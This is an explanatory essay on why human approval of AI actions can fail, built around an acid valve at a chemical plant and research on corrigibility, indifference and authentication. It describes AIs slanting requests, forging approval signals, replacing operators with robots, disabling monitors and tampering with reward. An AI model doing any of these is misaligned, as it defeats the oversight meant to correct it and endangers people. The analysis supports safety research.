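# How human approval of AI actions can fail: accidental, coerced, manipulated and uninformed presses, and whether a human can be the judge of safety

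## What a human approval is supposed to do

Human approval is a safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI). Before the AI does anything with serious consequences, it must describe the action to a person and get that person's agreement. Software companies already build this rule into AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or making payments with little supervision. The rule is attractive because a person looks at each case as it comes up, so nobody has to list in advance everything the AI should avoid.

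The person is usually called the operator, and the rule is an approval gate. The gate registers only a press, meaning whatever click, keystroke or electrical signal the system treats as the operator's decision. Most objections to human approval concern ways a press can occur without the judgement that should inform it.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose an AI operates the valves of a chemical plant and must ask the shift engineer before it opens one. One night a storage tank is nearly full of acid and a delivery is due at six. The AI sends a request to the engineer's screen, asking to open valve 12 for ten minutes and move about two cubic metres of acid into an empty holding tank. The engineer notices the request, reads it and knows which pipes it concerns. The engineer may then look up the holding tank's last inspection or ask the AI a question. With a clear head and under no threat,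 the engineer decides that the plan is sound and presses "approve". The control system registers the press as approval of this one request. The AI opens valve 12 for ten minutes and does nothing else.

Any of these steps can fail while the later ones go on working, and the record will then show a perfectly ordinary approval.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail at the plant |
|---|---|---|
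| Description | The AI states what it will do and what will probably follow | The AI omits that the holding tank still contains a cleaning agent that reacts with acid |
| Reception | The engineer notices the request and reads it | It is the fortieth request of the night, and the engineer approves it unread |
| Understanding | The engineer grasps what the action means for the plant | The chemistry is beyond anything the engineer knows |
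| Judgement | The engineer weighs the action by sound reasoning | The AI plays on the engineer's fear of missing a target, or a drug clouds the engineer's mind |
| Free decision | The engineer's answer follows from that judgement | Someone threatens to have the engineer dismissed |
| Press | The hand does what the engineer decided | An elbow lands on the button |
| Registration | The system accepts the engineer's press and no other signal | A faulty wire, an intruder or the AI itself supplies the signal |
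| Execution | The AI does exactly what the engineer approved | The valve stays open for an hour |

Computer security has a similar chain. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), treats a security warning as a message that a user has to notice, attend to, understand and apply, with a possible failure at each step. People skip and repeat steps in practice, so Cranor offers the chain as a checklist rather than a model of the mind. For example, web browsers used to mark an encrypted connection with a small picture of a lock. Some users in the studies Cranor collects had never noticed the lock, and an eye-tracking study found that most users did not look for it. Designers easily miss this sort of failure because the message did appear on the screen. Other researchers showed that a malicious website could make a browser display the lock without an encrypted connection.

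### Why silence has to mean no

Several other controls look like an approval gate but work differently. A stop button halts the AI when a human presses it. A reward button signals to a learning AI that it has just done well, so that it does more of the same, but doesn't block any action. In after-the-fact monitoring, people read the records once the AI has acted, which may reveal a bad pattern but cannot undo the release of the acid. If the developers use the engineer's approvals as training data, the approve button is also a reward button, and the AI learns from each press what gets the engineer to press it.

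When nobody acts, a stop button lets the AI continue, while an approval gate blocks its action. An accidental press therefore has opposite effects on the two. An engineer who leans on the stop button by mistake halts the plant, which usually just loses some production but is occasionally dangerous, as when it stops a cooling pump in the middle of a reaction. An engineer who leans on the approve button opens a valve without anyone having considered whether it should be opened. If the engineer faints, the AI continues under a stop button, but the gate stays shut. A shut gate is usually safer, unless the action awaiting approval is the release of dangerous pressure.

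Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early example of why a lack of objection may not mean approval in the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user, who is in a wheelchair, wants to get an aged mother out of a burning building and specifies the outcome as her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and steers strongly away from any future in which the user presses it. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes the user first, so the button is never pressed and the outcome scores very well.

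Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the essay is about the complexity of human values and that the pump is not an AI. Its button is still relevant to human approval. The pump selects futures in which the user doesn't press the button, which include futures where the user is dead as well as ones where the user is content. Requiring approval rules out the first kind, because a dead user can't approve anything. But if a device selected futures in which the user does press a button to approve, those would include futures where the user was deceived or terrified into pressing it, as well as ones where the user was persuaded.

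### The conditions of a valid approval

Medicine has faced a related problem for decades, because a doctor needs a patient's decision but gets a signature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Another reference article, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists the parts into which bioethicists often divide it: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent itself. The same article reports that some researchers conclude that many agreements that pass for informed consent in clinics fall far short of it.

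The elements apply to the plant with little change. An approval is valid if the operator intentionally made the press after judging the action, and was competent, adequately informed and acting freely.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, a competent and willing person must also understand what they are authorising. This understanding can be adequate without being complete. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person hasn't understood everything the other side should have disclosed. So the AI may have to give an engineer a pump's full vibration record, but the engineer's approval can be valid even if they don't understand the record, as long as they know what will flow where and what the danger is.

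People also consent to an act as it was described to them, and their consent may not cover the same act described differently. Bromwich and Millum begin with a 1963 case in which researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into patients without telling them that the cells were cancerous. Agreeing to an injection of "cells" is not agreeing to an injection of cancer cells. Similarly, an engineer who approves "transfer to the holding tank" has not approved mixing acid with whatever is already in the tank.

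The analogy with medical consent is flawed because patients decide for themselves, while the engineer decides for the crew and the town downwind. A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion against all medical advice, but the engineer has no comparable right to gamble on other people's behalf. A patient's consent can also make permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault, whereas the engineer's approval does not make it permissible to release poison gas. The approval is meant to catch the release before it happens, so the definition requires that the operator has actually judged the action, which ordinary consent does not require.

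For the same reason, it is not enough for the engineer to have a fair opportunity to understand the request. If the engineer approves it without reading it, the acid still flows. Some philosophers relax the medical standard in this way, and the view is popular. They hold that a patient who ignores a clear explanation is solely to blame for not understanding it. That may be the right way to divide responsibility between doctor and patient, but it does not make an unread approval any safer.

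A refusal needs to meet a much lower standard than an approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a patient's "no" often counts even when the patient lacks the information or capacity for a valid "yes". A gate should treat the engineer's "no" the same way.

A valid approval can still be a mistake, since informed and careful people misjudge things. An invalid press may be harmless, as when an elbow hits the button on a request the engineer was about to approve anyway. The dangerous case is the false approval, a press that lets through an action the operator would have refused under the conditions of valid approval.

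### From the genie's preview to the permission prompt

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a mechanism similar to the approval gate. He used "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A genie-with-a-preview would first show the user the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation. Bostrom thought a preview was, on balance, worth having. An order to stop or undo seemed to him much less reliable, because an AI that had come to treat the earlier command as its final goal would disregard the new one.

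How much the preview helps depends on what the AI knows about its user. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that the future is too big to describe in full, so the AI has to summarise it and will mention a troubling detail only if it suspects that the user might mind. If the AI is wrong about the user's values and does not know how it is wrong, the summary will leave out what matters. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky (2016) accordingly sets the more demanding task of enabling the user to establish, through further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

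Also in 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. At the plant, the AI would predict the engineer's verdict on opening valve 12, on leaving it shut and on calling for help, then do whichever scored best without needing the engineer to press anything. Because the agent predicts the engineer's rating of each action rather than of its outcome, it will not pursue a clever plan whose merits the engineer could not see. This limits its usefulness, but Christiano hoped it would also make the agent's mistakes mild and easy to correct.

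In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, started from the fairly hopeful assumption that AIs will basically do what people intend. Even then, companies run by AI could move so much faster than companies run by people that humans would gradually lose control. Schulman proposed a "leash" that the AI enforces on itself, which requires it to get human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee. The human has to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "Okay", and the AI might have to teach some background and set a quiz to make sure. Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed" and listed objections to it. Businesses would want to drop it because it slows them down, and regulators might extend it until AIs could not do useful work, much as union lobbying has kept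 conductors on New York's subway trains.

Developers have so far built simpler systems. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an October 2026 guide for programmers, explains how to require human approval for chosen operations of a coding agent. When code written by the AI tries to use one of these operations, the system records the operation and its exact inputs, then pauses. If a human approves, the code runs again from the start, reusing the logged results of completed steps, and carries out the held operation. For longer tasks, the guide recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone more senior or lapses. It also advises developers to show users exactly what an action will do, but it includes no quiz to check that they have understood. The registration step is also minimal, at least in the guide's sample approval screen, where the button sends the name "admin" no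 matter who clicks it.

### Why an AI may gain from influencing the button

Suppose the plant's AI has the goal of high production. Opening valve 12 would add V to its score, and a refusal would add nothing. If the engineer will approve with probability p, the request adds p × V to the score on average. A better plan raises p, but a description that leaves out the cleaning agent also raises it, as does a request timed for the end of a long shift. If the honest request succeeds 60% of the time and the slanted one 90%, the slanted request adds 0.3 × V more on average. An AI that maximises this score alone will choose the slanted request unless slanting also lowers its average score by at least that much.

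If developers reward an AI for finished tasks, and tasks finish only after the engineer presses the approval button, training will strengthen whatever wording tended to come before presses. The AI can develop a persuasive style that nobody asked for, even if it has no hostility towards the engineer and no plan to persuade them.

The argument applies only if the AI's score depends on the press or on what the press unlocks, the AI can raise p by means other than merit, and using those means has little downside for the AI. It would not apply to an AI that cooperated with human correction and did not manipulate people, which researchers call corrigible. Christiano's design is meant to achieve the same result in a different way, because slanting a description is itself an action, and an engineer who understood it would rate it badly.

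Yudkowsky was not convinced, and argued with Christiano beneath *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. He worried that a powerful search for approvable proposals would find one that the human approves by mistake and that kills the human. Christiano conceded that something may go wrong if a system optimises its plans to pass a test meant to catch objectionable ones, but thought that no one should ever build it that way. An ordinary approval gate comes uncomfortably close to that design whenever the AI's reward depends on being approved. The Arbital entry lists as an unsolved problem how an AI could explain things to its programmers without treating their reaction as a quantity to maximise.

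Slanting the request makes the engineer more likely to approve but doesn't guarantee it, whereas an AI that can send the approval signal itself doesn't need to persuade the engineer.

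## When something other than the operator presses the button

The engineer's decision is only one possible cause of an approval signal. The argument against trusting the signal runs like this:

1. The control system responds to a signal.
2. The signal can occur without the operator having decided anything.
3. The AI gains from such a signal, or at least loses nothing by it.
4. So a press does not establish that the operator made a decision.

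The conclusion needs only the first two premises, since a faulty wire can cause the failure without any motive. The third premise affects how often the failure happens. A short circuit opens valve 12 at random, perhaps once in ten years, but an AI that gains from false signals has a reason to look for ways to produce them.

The first premise is hard to avoid because a machine cannot detect a decision directly. It has to measure something, such as a voltage or a fingerprint, that things other than the decision can also cause. The most designers can do is choose a signal that very little else will produce.

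The plant's equipment determines how far the second premise holds. If the approve button appears on a computer that the AI also controls, the AI can send the approval signal while the engineer is away. Putting the button on a separate device makes this much harder.

The third premise is the most disputed. In the earlier example, an honest request succeeded 60% of the time. A forged approval always succeeds, so it gains the agent 0.4 × V more on average, minus whatever the agent loses by forging it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent treats the process that sets its goals, including the people who enforce them, as another part of its environment to shape. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such arguments show much without further assumptions. Resisting shutdown may serve one of an AI's goals, but other goals, such as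 respecting people's preferences, may outweigh it. Likewise, an AI that cares enough about whether the engineer really agreed gains nothing by faking the agreement. However, developers install approval gates largely because they can't be sure that their AI cares about this. Another argument requires only that the AI not care either way.

### The robot operator

This argument grew out of research on corrigible AI. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed four things that a corrigible AI must do at a minimum:

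- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

All four criteria refer to the programmers, so an AI that replaced the programmers would violate the criteria as worded in English. But in the paper's mathematical model, the AI observes either "pressed" or "not pressed", and the programmers matter only because they affect the probability of each.

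Stuart Armstrong (2017), one of the paper's co-authors, notes in *Corrigibility thoughts II* that designers usually define a correction as a narrow physical or digital event, such as a button press or a charge in a wire, and then rely on a human in the room to cause it at the right times. Even if neither the AI nor anything it builds ever manipulates this operator, the AI can still replace the operator with a robot or a second wire. If the definition does not include the operator, a robot that presses the button in exactly the same circumstances is just as good from the AI's point of view.

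Armstrong lists some things that might keep the AI from replacing the operator. The replacement may be expensive, the operator may have information the AI is trying to get, or the AI may have a rough rule against harming humans that happens to apply.

There are other reasons for the AI to prefer the robot. The AI might learn the operator's private information more efficiently by having a machine read it from the operator's brain. It might also gain from a robot whose verdicts are the same on average as the operator's but more extreme. Suppose the AI can produce ten units of output or ten of purity but not both, and the engineer is going to set a goal that weights them equally. The AI can then score at most five. If a robot instead picks one of the two at random as the goal, the average goal is unchanged, but the AI can score ten either way.

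Armstrong's last motive is the most awkward because it comes from wanting the safety system to work. Humans are mortal, so an AI that wants to preserve the means of its own correction may think it prudent to replace them. The plant's engineer sleeps, gets sick and may resign, so an AI instructed to keep the approval system running could treat the engineer as the system's least reliable component.

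The argument shows that a definition has a gap, but not that any particular AI would exploit it. The drawbacks of replacing the operator may well outweigh the benefits when the replacement is a physical robot, but they are much smaller when it is a few lines of software.

### Who counts as the operator

Armstrong suggests three remedies: defining the operator properly, which he calls very tricky; securing the operator physically and cognitively; or hoping that the AI learns early not to harm them. Securing the operator is the most practical, but it depends on locks, guards and limits on what the AI may send to the control room. A capable enough AI might bypass them all.

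A commenter on the essay, The_Jaded_One, proposed giving the AI an abstract notion of one agent creating another, then telling it that its operator is the agent that created it. The commenter thought an AI that understood and cared about its creator from the start would avoid whole classes of disaster. Armstrong replied that a physical event seems much easier to define than an operator or a subagent.

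The proposal also picks out the wrong person at the plant. A software company created the AI, and the shift engineer may never have met anyone who works there. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI may have to answer to several parties at once, such as the company that built it, the business that deploys it, its operator and the people who use it, and that these parties can want different things. Whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. The same work distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people entitled to instruct it (its legitimate principals), from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. An AI that obeys every press of the button is submissive in this sense.

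Some researchers have tried to make the AI care about the person instead of the button. In a story in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), armed men ask an agent where its principal is. The agent keeps quiet because a principal who is hurt or in prison could not correct it. Such an agent would have no reason to replace the engineer with a robot, provided it correctly identifies its principal. Thorstad takes a smaller step in the same direction by writing of a "shutdown request" instead of a shutdown button, since people can ask an AI to stop in many ways, though the AI still has to recognise who is asking.

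### Indifference to the press

Another approach is to remove the AI's interest in the button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the human. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to do this.

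Let u be the AI's utility function, which gives each possible world a score, and let X be the event that sets off the detonator. Take all the worlds that share a history up to the moment of X. Call those in which X then occurs E₁, and those in which it does not E₀. For every world in E₁, Armstrong replaces u with

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U is the average utility of a set of worlds. The correction makes the two sets equally good on average, so the AI no longer cares how likely X is. Armstrong recommended a random event such as a quantum measurement for X, partly so that its probability would stay constant. A button under a person's finger is quite different, because the AI can affect whether the person presses it.

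Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their AI scores Uₙ, its normal utility, if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it scores Uₛ + f, where Uₛ rewards a proper shutdown and

f = E[Uₙ | not pressed] − E[Uₛ | pressed]

Here E means the expected value, given the AI's first action.

Suppose a full night's production is worth 100 to the plant's AI, an orderly shutdown is worth 20, and the engineer has a 50% chance of pressing the stop button. Leaving the button alone is worth 60 on average. Disabling it guarantees a full night's production but subtracts 1, so it is worth 99, and the AI disables the button. With the correction, f adds 80 to the value of a shutdown. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100 whether or not the engineer presses it, while disabling it is still worth 99, so the AI leaves it alone.

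Suppose the AI could replace the engineer with a device that presses the stop button at random, and that this would save enough electricity to be worth 1. Under the corrected utility, replacing the engineer is worth 101 and keeping the engineer is worth 100, so the AI replaces the engineer. Unlike Armstrong's robot, the device does not have to press at the right times, because the AI is indifferent to how often the button is pressed. The formula removes the AI's incentive to influence the button, but has no term for the person whose judgement the press is meant to express.

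Similarly, Soares and colleagues proved that an AI with this utility function would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that new equipment under its control obeyed the shutdown button. They also found that the AI may have an incentive to press the button itself. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the AI the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the AI builds the arm. A later paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), tries to prevent this sort of rigging by using what would have happened if the AI had followed a default policy.

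More recent designs still need someone to specify who the operator is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method in which the AI can refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. Its reward equals what it would expect to get if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their written reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When models with the ordinary goal learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Models with the transformed goal did so 1% of the time, although they tried to cheat about as often. The method's guarantee covers only corrections that arrive through "designated channels",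 and Hudson warns that someone must decide which channels these are and who may use them.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) criticises indifference for failing to ensure that the AI is honest or that the systems it builds are also corrigible. Nayebi's AI ranks deference to the human first and a working off switch second, above truthfulness, caution and its task. But the model defines the reply the AI waits for as coming from the human, so it cannot represent a forged reply.

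### Learning from an approval signal the AI can corrupt

When approvals also serve as training data, a forged one does further damage, because training makes the AI more likely to repeat whatever corrupted the signal. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to break this link. At each step:

1. The AI observes the situation.
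2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy, which is its current set of probabilities for choosing each action.
3. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other.
4. It receives a score for the action it asked about, which the executed action may have corrupted.
5. Training makes the action it asked about more or less likely, according to that score. The executed action earns nothing.

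Suppose the AI can either open valve 12, which the engineer would score at 5, or tamper, which the engineer would score at 0 but which adds 100 to whatever score the AI receives. In ordinary training, opening the valve scores 5 and tampering scores 100. Now suppose the AI draws the action it takes separately from the action it asks the engineer about, and that it tampers a tenth of the time. Tampering then adds an average of 10 to every score. Asking about the valve scores 15 and asking about tampering scores 10, so the valve still leads by 5 and training favours opening it.

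The paper compares this method with an impractical one in which a human scores each proposal before the AI carries it out, much like an approval gate. An action cannot corrupt a score that the human has already given. Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without making the AI wait, but the AI then carries out actions nobody has approved. The method is for training, and the plant would want to use it in a simulator.

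The researchers tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback in the positions of movable blocks, so the agent could change its score by disturbing them. They counted a run as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true score by more than ten.

| Training signal | Runs with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
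| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for one learning algorithm. With another, separating the actions reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from using approval and optimising only the current step, which gave the agent no reason to create opportunities for later tampering. The 6% in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from the blocks. The penalty failed because the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. Soares and colleagues predicted this kind of failure in 2015, arguing that penalties for deception would push an AI to search for forms of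 deception that the penalties did not cover.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, not a human, and its approval was accurate by design. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption was too strong for many real settings, since some actions might raise only their own scores. For example, an AI might arrange for the system to approve every request about valve 12, and decoupling would not remove the incentive to do so.

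*Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models altered files that defined their reward, though those files were not used in their training. *MONA* (2025) trains agents to optimise one step at a time, using an overseer's approval to account for long-term effects. It describes decoupled approval as a similar idea with stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations.

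### What authentication can establish

The plant could require proof that the approval came from the engineer, as banks do with their customers. It could use something like a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays inside a secure device and signs a message when its owner makes a gesture. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that a passkey's signed data include one flag for whether the user was present and another for whether the user was verified. The paper proposes a system, not yet fully built, in which a high-risk action by an AI needs a fresh signature from a person's own device. The signature covers only that action, so the AI could not reuse last week's approval of valve 12 tonight.

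Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, call a protocol approval-binding if no adversary can get the system to accept an approval that the human did not grant. They prove that no protocol can be approval-binding when every message between the human and the system passes through a computer that the AI controls. In that case, the AI sees everything the human sees and can send anything the human could send, so it can imitate the human perfectly.

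The remedy is a trusted device outside the AI's reach. The device must either show the engineer something the AI cannot read, such as a one-time code, or receive something from the engineer that the AI cannot forge, such as a physical button press. It also needs a similarly protected link to the valve controller. If the engineer might give the AI the approval key for convenience, the device must prove to the controller that it generated the key itself and that nobody can extract it.

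This answers much of the second premise. A plant with such a device would no longer have to worry about forged clicks from the AI's own computer. But the proof assumes that the AI cannot physically interact with the device, and a robot operator would. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that a determined human could set up a machine to press the button. They also leave aside whether the human engages with a request or merely rubber-stamps it. In their mathematics, the human's decision is a single bit that comes from outside the model.

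More cryptography would not fill that gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a signed token proves that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a human intended the particular action that followed. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, adds that neither authentication nor delegation is enough to show that a concrete request is authorised. A good system can establish which device signed and, with a fingerprint check, whose finger was on it, but not whether the engineer thought about the acid.

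### Deputies, scripts and perfect copies

Suppose the engineer falls ill and a deputy approves the transfer. Nothing has gone wrong if the plant has authorised the deputy, because "operator" is a role and the deputy now fills it. The deputy must still be competent and judge the request. Under Ganesan's rule for AI agents that pass work to one another, delegated authority can become narrower but never wider, and the same rule would also suit people. If the engineer instead lends the deputy their own badge, the deputy may judge the request just as well, but the record will name the wrong person and the plant will no longer control who decides.

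A script that the engineer wrote to click "approve" is a harder case. The engineer intended every press and is responsible for it, but nobody judged the request to open valve 12, so the approval is not valid. The engineer could fairly say they had judged the requests in advance if the script followed a narrow rule, such as approving small transfers of water between empty tanks, and the plant's managers knew of the rule and agreed to it. The managers would in effect have decided that those actions don't need a gate. A script that approves everything removes the gate for every action, while the records still list each action as approved.

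The hardest case is a robot that always decides as the engineer would. None of its presses is a valid approval, because the operator did not make them. But if it matches the decisions the engineer would make when competent, free and well informed, it never produces a false approval, which makes it safer than the real engineer when tired. If approval is only a filter for bad actions, it is hard to say what the plant loses by using the robot instead.

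Nobody could know that the robot was this good. Tests can compare it with the engineer only on cases that the engineer has also judged, and the gate matters most in unfamiliar cases. There is more reason for doubt if the AI built the robot, since the AI may gain from the robot's errors. The engineer has authority over the plant as well as good judgement, and can change their mind, ask for a different plan or decide that the AI should not be running the valves at all. A robot that can only press the approve button could do none of this on the engineer's behalf.

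## When the operator presses by accident

A secure device can prove that the engineer's own finger made the press, but the finger may not have done what the engineer decided. People use the word "accident" for several different errors:

- A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do. The engineer decides to refuse the acid transfer but clicks "approve", which is right next to "refuse".
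- A mode error is an action that would suit a different state of the system. The engineer thinks the screen is in training mode and approves the transfer as practice, but the screen controls the real valves.
- A mistake is an action that the person carries out exactly as intended, because of a false belief. The engineer believes that the holding tank is empty and approves.

Any of these produces a false approval if the engineer would have refused had they had the right information and pressed the button they intended. Distinguishing slips from mistakes matters because a safeguard against slips may do nothing to prevent mistakes.

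*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines about 1,000 errors, some of them from the work of the psychologist James Reason. Norman, also a psychologist, argues that a practised person only has to form a general intention, and learned routines take care of the details. A driver who means to stop at the fish shop follows the usual route home and misses the turning. Norman calls this a capture error, because a stronger habit has taken over. An engineer who has approved thirty-nine requests and means to refuse the fortieth could approve it out of habit. People also do the right thing to the wrong object, such as putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. The engineer might approve the request for valve 21 when they meant to approve the one for valve 12.

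Most of Norman's examples of mode errors come from computers. One experimental text editor accepted either text or commands, depending on its mode. If a user typed "edit" as text while the editor was in command mode, it destroyed the whole manuscript and disabled the normal way of undoing the damage. Norman classifies mode errors as slips, a category that excludes errors in setting goals and making decisions. Some slips fit more than one type. Reason recorded someone who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman lists this as a mode error but thinks it could also be a capture error.

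### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Two officials gave accounts consistent with a slip. Governor David Ige said that an employee of the state's emergency agency had "pushed the wrong button", and the agency's head described an errant mouse-click, according to Fortune's *FCC Chair Says Hawaii Lacked ‘Reasonable Safeguards’ to Prevent False Missile Alert* (2018).

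The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has authority over the US alert system, investigated and came to a different conclusion. Its attorney James Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave this sequence of events:

1. During a shift change, the outgoing supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to three officers over a speakerphone.
2. The message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack.
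3. The officer at the alert terminal later stated in writing that they had heard this sentence but not the word "exercise". The other officers understood that it was a drill.
4. The officer chose the template for a live alert from a menu that also contained test templates.
5. The software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes".

If the written statement is true, the officer made a mistake. They deliberately sent a live alert but were wrong about the missile. Wiley could not rule out a slip because the officer had refused to be interviewed, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". The FCC's final report in April concluded without reservation that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). Civil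 Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert; Top Administrator Resigns* (2018) reported that state investigators also found the officer had confused drills with real threats at least twice before. The evidence favours a mistake, although much of it depends on one person's account of what they heard.

The confirmation prompt could not prevent this mistake, because an officer who believes that a missile is coming is sure they want to send the alert. It would have done little to prevent other errors either, since the software used the same wording for tests and live alerts and did not show the text of the message again before sending it. An officer who meant to run a test but picked the wrong template, or who thought the software was in test mode, would have seen exactly the question they expected. The prompt could really only have stopped someone who had not meant to send anything.

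### How small slip rates add up

Even a careful engineer will sometimes slip. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 0.5% of the requests they should refuse. The chance of getting through n such requests without a false approval is 0.995ⁿ. For 200 requests this is about 37%, so the chance of at least one false approval is about 63%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the engineer could slip only about once in 3,900 bad requests.

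If the AI makes forty requests a night and one in twenty is bad, the engineer will see 200 bad requests in 100 nights. The calculation assumes that slips are independent, but they probably cluster on nights when the engineer is tired. At the same average rate, clustering makes a night with several false approvals more likely, but it also somewhat raises the chance of having none at all.

The same arithmetic applies to one bad request that the AI makes 200 times. If the gate lets the AI repeat a request after a refusal, and the engineer's slip rate stays at 0.5%, the AI is more likely than not to get approval by the 139th attempt, without deceiving anyone. The gate therefore needs to record refusals and require the AI to show what has changed before it asks again.

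### Why an AI might still wait for the operator

An AI that knows about the engineer's slips might do better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but the robot is unsure what U is. It has three options:

| Robot's choice | Human lets it proceed | Human switches it off |
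|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision. Its only goal is to benefit the human, who knows U, the action's value to them. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting gets the robot all the benefit of good actions and none of the harm of bad ones. The expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of acting at once and switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The human's decision is free information, which cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

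Suppose opening valve 12 is worth +10 if the holding tank is clean and −30 if it isn't, and the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that it is clean. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting for an engineer who never errs is worth 8. If the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability e in both directions, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below about 0.43. At a slip rate of 0.5%, waiting is worth 7.93, so occasional slips hardly weaken the case for asking. If the engineer decides by coin toss, waiting is worth only 1, and the AI does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a switch-off caused by lightning. If the switch-off is unrelated to the action's value, waiting for it is never better than the best other option.

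The engineer may be more prone to one error than the other, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows separate error rates for good and bad actions. Let f be the chance that the engineer refuses a good action and g the chance that they approve a bad one. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − f) − 6g. If the engineer approves everything, f = 0 and g = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. The AI may therefore have no incentive to bypass an engineer whose approval gives the plant no protection. Only wrong refusals can make waiting worth less than acting, but wrong approvals are the greater danger to the plant.

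Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which the human allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human, but at any β, the human is less likely to err when more is at stake. With β = 10, the engineer would refuse the good transfer about 27% of the time and approve the bad one only about 5% of the time. This may fairly describe difficult judgements, because a large harm is easier to see than a small one. It does not describe slips, such as an elbow landing on the button, which are just as likely when the tank is dangerous.

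A fixed slip rate matters much more when the potential harm is very large. If the bad outcome in the valve example were −30,000 instead of −30, waiting for an engineer who errs 0.5% of the time would be worth about −22, so the AI would do better to leave the valve shut without asking. Asking would be worthwhile only if the error rate were below about 0.13%.

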